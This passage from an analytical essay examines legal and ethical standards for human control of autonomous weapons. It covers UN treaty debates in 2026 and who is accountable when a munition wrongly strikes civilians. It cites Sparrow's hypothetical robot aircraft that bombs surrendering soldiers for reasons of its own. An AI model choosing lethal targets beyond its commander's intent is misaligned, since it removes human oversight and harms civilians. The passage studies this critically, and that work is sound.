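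The report requires "control and human judgment", and delegations argued at length about the order of those words. The earlier draft said "human judgement and control". Israel objected that some readers would take this to mean continuous human control while the weapon operates. Pakistan replied that if the text said only "control", readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway was also sceptical of the new order and said the old wording was already a major concession. These statements come from an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

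The text lists measures that give the phrase some meaning. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), states should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon as far as feasible. Whether a munition without a communications link meets the last condition depends on how one interprets "feasible". A force might say that jamming makes a recall impossible, and a critic could answer that the force could have given the munition a permission that expires.

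The draft also contained a safeguard relevant to software that predicts its commander's decisions. Human Rights Watch's statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), supported assurances that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. Under such a rule, a munition couldn't add fuel lorries to its targets at 07:00 because its software predicted that the commander would want them. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of armed conflict, which would permit changes based on an accurate guess about the commander's wishes as long as the resulting attack was lawful.

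Evidence of a match would have been more clearly relevant under the draft report than under the final one. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. But according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a later meeting that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Scenario tests that compare the munition's decisions with those of officers could help show that people have this understanding.

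### The Red Cross and the treaty campaign

In the September debate, the International Committee of the Red Cross said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. A good match helps the commander anticipate the effects. To direct and limit them, she also has to choose the area, the hours and the warhead, and have a way to cancel the attack if the facts change.

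ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person or whose target profile represents one, so even a close match to a commander's decisions would not make such a weapon acceptable to the Red Cross. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire them. Software that perfectly copied a lawful commander's judgment would address the concern about surrendering soldiers, but not the concern about who might acquire the weapon, because a new owner could replace the software.

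Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asks for "meaningful human control". The coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of that control. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the coalition, also wants the text to keep the ability to deactivate a weapon, and wants a ban on weapons that target people.

| Standard | Could a well-matched launcher hunter without a link meet it? | What is needed besides the match |
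|---|---|---|
| US directive | Yes | A commander who judges the particular mission, limits on time and area, and software that staff can explain |
| UN expert group's 2026 text | Perhaps | A responsible chain of command, operational limits, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible |
| Red Cross | Only in narrow conditions | Targets that are military by nature, and people who can foresee and limit the effects of this attack |
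| Treaty campaign | Probably not | Users who understand the weapon, and the ability to deactivate it |

None of the four standards counts a close match between a weapon's decisions and a commander's as human control. This seems right, because each standard is meant to keep people in charge of the use of force, and a machine that makes the same decisions they would could leave them with nothing to do. A close match is evidence about whether people can foresee what the weapon will do, which is one part of each standard. It matters more for tracking, the condition that a system respond to human moral reasons, but the same theory also requires tracing, the condition that somebody understand the system and accept responsibility for it.

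### Two proposals to locate control in command

Some military writers think all of this focuses too much on the weapon's last minutes. Deveraux argues that the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and define appropriate human judgment "throughout the engagement process". He rejects classifying weapons by whether a human is "in the loop", and quotes Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer who worked on AI ethics, as saying that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. Deveraux thinks American policy explains how to get a weapon approved but gives too little guidance on when a commander may use it.

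He proposes to fill this gap with four sets of rules, which would apply to the launcher hunt roughly as follows:

- Certification: the officers who plan the hunt would need training and a formal qualification in autonomous weapons.
- Authority: if certified staff planned the attack through the normal legal process, that would count as the human judgment needed to launch. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for unnecessarily senior commanders.
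- Restrictions: some limits on targets and situations would apply everywhere, and a checklist would make the staff set others for this town and this morning.
- Accountability: the force would have to report and investigate unintended attacks, and share the lessons with designers and trainers.

The proposal is practical, and an inspector could check most of it. Deveraux also claims more broadly that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions, and decide when and where to use them. This is harder to accept, because every autonomous weapon would then count as controlled, even the one that learned to attack whatever stood on gravel. People designed that weapon, gave it a mission and chose the town. An evaluator can learn nothing from a definition of control that every weapon meets, but can learn something by checking whether a force follows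 the four sets of rules.

He supports his case with precedents from three kinds of mission: hunting important targets, stopping incoming missiles, and denying ground to the enemy with mines. These show that American forces have long let machines act without direct supervision, but not that anyone controlled a mine after soldiers had laid it, or that a commander who changed her mind could do more than send people to remove it.

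The 2026 paper *Meaningful Human Command* starts from Australian military doctrine, in which command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. The paper argues that "meaningful human control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. As machines become more capable, the human role moves from control to command, and the way officers lead one another already provides a model for this.

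That model is mission command, which NATO has adopted as its overall philosophy. A commander states her intent, the outcome she wants and how much risk she will accept, and trusts her subordinates to work out the rest. Australian doctrine bases this trust on competence at the assigned task. Evidence of a close match could give the commander a reason to delegate to a munition, as a good record gives her a reason to delegate to a captain. On this account, she wouldn't need to approve each launcher.

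The comparison with a captain has limits. A captain who finds the launcher on the only bridge to the fuel depot can call headquarters and question the order. He knows that the commander may relieve him if he abuses her trust, and the two are supposed to trust each other. The munition offers competence, but it cannot question the order or take part in that trust. Mission command is also less uniform than in the model. The paper acknowledges that Western armed forces that claim to practise it do so in considerably different ways.

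### Whether control can end at activation

Both proposals face the objection that they allow a commander's control over a weapon to end at launch. The same issue had divided the UN talks for some time. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked in 2025 whether people could exercise judgment and control before a system selects its target.

A draft discussed in September 2026 allowed direct or indirect control, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with the law. Norway objected that this suggested a decision before activation would always be enough. Norway said it sometimes is, but the duty to take constant care to spare civilians requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished acting with care from having the capacity to act, and feared that the decision could replace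 control. A government could meet the draft's requirements by judging in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards.

Both countries could support wording based on an Irish proposal, under which people would remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore had already objected that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no operator could intervene meaningfully. Israel went further, saying that the law doesn't require a person to make a determination for each use and that people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

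Deveraux could defend his framework in a similar way, by arguing that judgment throughout an engagement includes choosing restrictions that still make sense after launch, and that commanders already fire munitions they can't recall. Supporters of the command model have a better answer. In that model, mission command has four functions: setting the intent, assigning roles, setting rules and limits, and monitoring the situation and its progress. Monitoring takes place after the orders go out, so a force that launched a munition and stopped paying attention would be doing mission command badly. The model's supporters can therefore require the force to keep watching wherever a link allows.

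Singapore's example holds for a gun that defends a ship, because little can change in the few seconds between switching it on and firing. It doesn't extend to a munition that searches a town for two hours. Norway sensibly replied to Singapore that it wasn't asking for constant control, but that if the law requires a person to make a judgment at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon then. One practical way to do this would be to limit the number of attacks a weapon can make before it needs a new authorisation.

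In the launcher hunt, human control could reasonably end at activation if the munition flew for ten minutes over an empty valley. If it flew over the town, the force would need a link to it, a permission that expired, or software that could recognise every change that would make the attack unlawful. Software that perfectly matched a commander's decisions might recognise those changes when the camera could see them. Whether that would satisfy the law depends on whether a person has to make the judgment, on which Jensen and the Red Cross disagree.

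Norway's principle does not cover every reason a commander might want to stop an attack. Suppose that at 07:20 the commander learns that the launcher's crew wants to defect and bring the vehicle with them. The attack would still be lawful, so the law of armed conflict does not require the force to keep a way of stopping it, but the commander would badly want one. A force that wants its commanders to remain in command may therefore need to do more than meet the legal standard for human control.

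### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the expert group's report. The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The members endorsed the report's contents but didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

They chose between several plans for the group's next mandate. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the compromise that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had offered in October.

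| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | A document whose legal status is left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

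Under the adopted mandate, the group will write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". It must set out how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and how states can implement it, and consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. Its 2028 report will recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞 notes that the word "negotiate" doesn't appear in the mandate. The mandate still goes further than the 2023 one, which asked the group only for elements of an instrument.

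Support for binding rules was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from halfway through the conference, though JURIST describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Unlike the General Assembly, which can decide by majority, the convention works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block a treaty mandate. JURIST names the United States and Russia among the major military powers that opposed one.

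The United States argued that governments can apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changes. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia holds that existing law fully applies and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria wants a treaty partly to avoid differing national interpretations.

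The argument over "control and human judgment" supports Austria on this point. Some states agree that existing law is sufficient but disagree about whether it requires a person to judge each attack, so they reach different answers when they apply it. A treaty might not settle the matter if states could agree only on wording that each side interprets differently. The Red Cross complained that the expert group had mostly restated general principles and failed to agree on specific prohibitions.

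Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said the result would delay a ban on weapons that target people. The expert group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027. It too must adopt its report by consensus, so any member can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. Any protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

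An evaluator will have to apply national standards for at least the next two years, and these can differ within one operation. Belgium and the United States are NATO allies, but Belgium asked for a binding protocol and the United States opposed one. An American commander might be satisfied that she had exercised enough judgment before launching a munition, while a Belgian representative in the same headquarters might also want to know how she would stop it after launch.

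## Deciding who is accountable for a wrongful strike

States ask for human control partly so that somebody can answer for an attack that goes wrong. Who should answer depends on what caused the error and who could have known about it beforehand.

Suppose that at 07:40 the launcher-hunting munition, circling the town with a working video link, labels a vehicle beside the apartment block as a loaded launcher and dives. The vehicle is a mobile crane. The attack kills the crane's driver and three residents. An operator had twelve seconds to press an abort button and didn't press it. Investigators might find any of these causes:

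- **Shared mistake.** Builders had stacked drainpipes on the crane. When investigators show the munition's pictures to ten officers who don't know the outcome, all ten see a loaded launcher.
- **Known fault.** It was an ordinary crane. In trials the munition had attacked 12 of 40 cranes parked beside buildings, although officers hardly ever made that mistake. The test report advised keeping it out of towns.
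- **Unforeseen fault.** It was an ordinary crane, and the munition had ignored all 300 cranes in its trials. That morning, low sun through scaffolding threw stripes of shadow across the crane, and the software took them for launch tubes. Nobody had thought of testing for this.

### What a prosecutor must prove

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) sets out four things a prosecutor usually has to establish to convict a person of a war crime. The person's conduct must relate to an armed conflict and amount to a serious violation of the law, such as attacking civilians. The person must also have had the required state of mind and have taken part in a way the law recognises, for instance by committing the crime, ordering it or helping with it.

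The state of mind is usually the obstacle, because hardly anyone would deliberately send a munition to hit a crane. Additional Protocol I requires the person to have acted "wilfully". The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. The table shows how both standards apply to a commander who launches the munition.

| The commander's state of mind | Protocol I | Rome Statute |
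|---|---|---|
| She wants the munition to kill residents | Covered | Covered |
| She wants to hit a launcher, but is practically certain that the munition will attack civilians | Covered | Covered |
| She knows it may well attack a crane and takes that unjustified risk (recklessness) | Covered, on the usual reading | Probably not |
| She never reads the test report that would have warned her (negligence) | Not covered | Not covered |

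Most of the dispute is about recklessness. The Red Cross and international tribunals read "wilfully" as including it. But Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the International Criminal Court, in its case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, declined to extend liability to people who merely foresee a risk and accept it. Some lawyers still think the Rome Statute allows liability in such cases, and national laws may go further. The commander in the known-fault case might therefore be guilty in one court and not in another. The United States has ratified neither treaty, so American law would normally apply to an American officer.

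If the munition is known to attack 30 per cent of cranes beside buildings, a flight past one such crane might result in a wrongful attack. But an officer who authorises 20 of these flights can be almost sure of at least one wrongful attack, because the chance of none is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 per cent. The Rome Statute covers a person who knows that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that this describes the officer who approved all 20 flights, even if it doesn't describe anyone who approved a single flight.

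The operator's case is different because he is accused of doing nothing, while the treaties mostly describe war crimes as acts. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The drafters of the Rome Statute dropped a general clause on omissions, and scholars disagree about what follows from that. Even where the law punishes omissions, the operator is liable only if he had a duty to stop the attack and was able to do so. The duty to suspend an unlawful attack falls on those who carry it out, and his lawyer could argue that he was only monitoring the attack. He may also have been unable to stop it, if twelve seconds was too short to recognise a crane.

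Bo also points out that a munition which confuses cranes with launchers is more likely to break the ban on indiscriminate attacks than the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. But neither treaty defines a separate war crime for indiscriminate attacks that violate distinction. Courts have treated such attacks as attacks on civilians, though that crime doesn't easily fit someone who risked civilians' lives without meaning to target them.

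Lowering the required state of mind might not help much. The Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises Bo's argument that automation changes the conditions in which people perceive and judge risks, so in most cases where people and machines work together, it would be impossible to prove even that someone accepted a risk.

### State responsibility and military discipline

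A state is responsible for its agents' violations of the law of armed conflict, even without proof that a particular agent had a guilty mind. State responsibility also covers failures to take precautions, which are not war crimes in themselves. In the known-fault case, a court could find that the state neglected feasible precautions by sending the munition into a town, even if it couldn't establish which planner had ignored the test report. The state would then owe reparation. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* points out that state and individual responsibility operate side by side, so the state would still be responsible if an officer were convicted, and compensating the families wouldn't clear the officer.

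There must still be a violation, and Bo and colleagues say it can be hard to establish whether unintended harm is one. In the shared-mistake case, there may be no violation if the staff did everything feasible to verify the target. The families would then depend on a voluntary payment.

Military discipline can cover carelessness that falls short of a war crime. American military law, for example, defines simple negligence as a failure to take the care that a reasonably careful person would have taken in similar circumstances. Bo and colleagues suggest that ignoring a weapon's manual might qualify. Some states criminalise certain negligent war crimes, while others treat the same conduct as an administrative or disciplinary matter. But in disciplinary cases the force judges its own members, and a reprimand may seem an inadequate response to four deaths.

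### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report or punish them. The "should have known" standard looks well suited to a weapon with a measured error rate.

The doctrine is hard to apply to a machine because it requires somebody else to have committed a crime. An article on the legal website Rethinking SLIC notes that a robot can't form criminal intent, so there may be no underlying crime for the commander to answer for. She can't punish a munition either, only ground it or have engineers repair it. The doctrine would apply easily if the operator had recognised the crane and let the attack continue because he wanted to kill the residents, and the commander knew he had done this before.

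Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), uses the doctrine mainly as a model for how much control people need. Miller, a US Army lawyer, observes that a commander doesn't control every pull of a trigger, yet answers for how she runs the operation. He therefore defines meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. Designers would have to make it possible for a commander to:

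- understand what the weapon can and can't do, and explain this to her forces
- limit at least where and when it operates
- investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

His example is an anti-tank weapon that misidentifies vehicles slightly more often than people do. A commander could keep it on roads far from towns and support her infantry in the towns with helicopters, whose human pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians. To use it nearer a town, she might need to program in places it must not fire on, or have a person supervise it. The commander in the known-fault case could have used the simplest of these limits, as the test report advised.

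Miller accepts that a commander wouldn't be liable for a truly unforeseeable error, just as she wouldn't be if a satellite-guided bomb went astray. But he argues that an error can be unforeseeable only the first time, so the commander must then have it investigated and take reasonable steps to prevent another. He quotes Michael Meier, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, who thinks the issue is whether the commander's "confidence in the system is reasonable".

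This works well once investigators have identified a fault, but it isn't always clear what counts as the same error. If scaffolding shadows next make the munition attack a fuel lorry, a force might call that a new error. Munitions that share software may also make the "first" error several times in one morning. Miller also says that a commander who fails to investigate a malfunction and keeps using the weapon could face criminal liability. A charge of command responsibility would face the difficulty described earlier, because a malfunction is not a subordinate's crime.

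### How evidence of a match affects blame

The table gives the likely position of each person in the crane strike. National law could change several of the entries.

| | Shared mistake | Known fault | Unforeseen fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Probably not to blame, since trained officers also saw a launcher | Depends on whether anyone warned him about cranes and whether he had time to act | Probably not to blame |
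| Commander | Not to blame if she took feasible precautions | Discipline, or prosecution where the law covers recklessness, if she knew of the fault | Not to blame for this strike, but must act before the next |
| Reviewing official | To blame only if the review overlooked a feasible check | Discipline for approving use in towns or withholding the warning | To blame only if a competent reviewer would have asked for tests in such light |
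| Developer | Probably not to blame | Answerable for hiding the fault, but much less so after disclosing it | Must help find the cause and correct it |
| State | Responsible if it neglected feasible checks | Probably responsible for failing to take precautions | Unclear, though it can still compensate the families |

Developers are the least likely to be criminally liable. An engineer who deliberately programmed the munition during a war to attack civilians would clearly be liable. But an engineer who did careless work in peacetime probably lacks the required state of mind, and a prosecutor would also have to connect that work with a later armed conflict.

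In the shared-mistake case, the ten officers' answers are good evidence that a reasonable person with those pictures would have made the same error, but they don't show that the commander decided to attack the crane. She had never seen it, and a court can't convict her of the munition's decision merely because it closely matches the one she would have made.

The match doesn't automatically excuse her either. She can't defend the strike just by showing that she would have been fooled too, because in a staffed strike she wouldn't have been the only safeguard. An analyst might have known about the building work, or the pilot might have noticed the crane's hook. If the force removed those checks by sending a munition, an investigator should ask whether the force could feasibly have kept them.

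Evidence that a munition's targeting decisions match a commander's can increase her responsibility, because she can use it to predict what the munition will do. Suppose tests show that it copies her habit of ignoring people who may be sheltering in basements. If she reads that result and launches the munition over a district full of occupied basements, she can't call the deaths unforeseeable. She is accountable because she knew what it would do, so she would be equally accountable if it had copied someone else.

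People gain this kind of knowledge from test results only if they receive them. Bo and colleagues say users may assume that others before them developed and tested the weapon in good faith. They also report a suggestion that legal reviews could help prove knowledge. The review's advice would go into the weapon's manual, and a user who departed from it would find it harder to plead ignorance. If the reviewing official left the warning about cranes out of the manual, the official would bear more of the blame. But Miller notes that a commander also has to seek out information reasonably available to her, and can't rely on assurances she should have known were unreliable.

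If officers are accountable only for what they actually knew, a force has an incentive to avoid testing, because officers who never test the munition on cranes can't know that it attacks cranes. A "should have known" standard removes much of that incentive, as does discipline for negligence. An evaluator can help by recording the tests that nobody ran as well as those the munition failed.

### The responsibility gap

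Some philosophers argue that for certain machines there would be nobody to hold responsible at all. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about machines that learn, such as adaptive lifts and robot pets:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. The instructions for an ordinary machine pass control from the maker to the user. If a properly used candle burns down a house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.
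3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it follows, so neither the maker nor the user can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be held responsible.

The third step is weaker when engineers freeze a munition's software before launch. Bo and colleagues report that some states have said they would never use weapons that keep learning in the field. Nobody can read a frozen neural network's rules directly, but testers can measure how often it fails. Matthias replies that statistics don't settle who is responsible for a particular failure, since knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors. He is right, but statistics do help in judging whether it was reasonable to use the machine. He also assumes that society can't do without learning machines, but a commander can often choose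 another weapon or call off the attack.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines something more independent than the launcher hunter. A robot aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding them. His argument runs as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
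2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the machine's limits, or if it made choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target, because her orders did not determine that choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Nobody is responsible, so using such a machine is unethical.

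He compares these machines to child soldiers, who can make choices but can't fully answer for them, and whose commanders don't fully control them.

Militaries usually reply that the commander accepts the risk when she sends the weapon into action. Sparrow agrees for existing weapons, which he likens to long-range artillery whose shells may land off target. The launcher hunter has no aims of its own, so by his reasoning it should probably be treated like artillery. He thinks holding the commander responsible becomes less fair as machines make more of the targeting choice themselves. But a commander who launches a munition in a town against the testers' advice can be blamed for that decision, even if she did not choose the crane as the target.

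That reply doesn't help with the unforeseen fault, where the launch was reasonable. Sparrow allows that some deaths in any war are accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. A force could therefore count how many of its investigations into a weapon end with nobody who can be held responsible. One in fifty would look like bad luck, but half would support Sparrow's case against using the weapon.

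In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) reject the first step of Sparrow's argument, that respect for the people killed requires an individual to be responsible for every death. They hold that the crucial question is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly. For the launcher hunter, the question is how much danger the residents bear so that aircrews can stay out of range. Answering it would not settle what the force owes the families.

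Institutions can settle part of the question of accountability in advance. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes "imputed accountability", which would connect legal duties to people who must answer for violations and omissions. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* treats the directive written before a mission as a kind of contract, which lawyers could examine after an incident. She also says people are not morally responsible for outcomes they couldn't have foreseen. So a force can name an officer beforehand who must explain a wrongful strike, see that the fault is corrected and arrange compensation, but naming her doesn't make her guilty of an unforeseeable error. She also has to understand the weapon, as the tracing condition requires, or she won't be able to explain much about the strike.

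Bo disputes that gaps in accountability for mistakes in war are inevitable, with or without AI. The crane strike partly supports her view. Someone could be held accountable for each version of it, although in the unforeseen case that might mean an explanation and a payment, with no one punished.

### Records an investigator needs

Blanchard and Bruun name two obstacles for investigators: software whose outputs nobody can easily explain, and the large number of people whose decisions shaped the weapon. The munition's own log of sensor data and identifications helps with the first. For the second, investigators need records of what people knew and when:

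- every test report, with its date and the names of those who received it
- the legal review, its conditions, and the version of the manual in force that day
- earlier errors and near misses, and what anyone did about them
- each software change since the last trials, and who approved it
- what the commander read and asked before she approved the launch
- the operator's training, and a recording of his screen and controls.

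Investigators can use these to work out which kind of error occurred. They first mix the munition's pictures with others and ask officers who don't know the outcome to identify the vehicles. They then run the same version of the software on altered pictures, removing the pipes from one and the shadows from another, to see which change makes it hold fire. Finally, they search the test and incident reports for similar errors. If they find none, they still have to ask whether a competent tester would have tried cranes in striped shadow.

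If nobody can discover why the munition attacked, Miller says commanders will probably have to restrict it severely or stop using it. A force may therefore lose more after an opaque weapon's first serious error than after a similar error by a weapon that engineers can examine. Independent investigators should hold copies of the records, since both the unit and the manufacturer may have reasons to get rid of them. The results also need to be made public in some form. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the Minab strike by late November.

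### When the nearest operator takes the blame

The operator is the easiest person to blame for the crane strike because he had an abort button, the recording shows that he didn't press it, and he is one named person. Dozens of people may have helped choose the training pictures or decide that one operator should watch eight munitions. The organisation that bought the weapon may also be running the inquiry, and would rather blame the operator than admit that it bought a faulty weapon.

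Sparrow raises the problem using the example of a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot may make the final decision with no means of knowing about the error. If the operator's screen in the crane strike had shown a small picture labelled "launcher, 97 per cent", and nobody had passed on the warning about cranes, punishing him would hold him to a standard that his equipment and superiors had prevented him from meeting.

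Investigators can test this by putting 20 similarly trained operators at the same console, with the same workload and information, and including the crane among many ordinary cases. If 18 of them stop the attack, the original operator should have to explain why he didn't. If 18 let it continue, a replacement for him would probably do the same.
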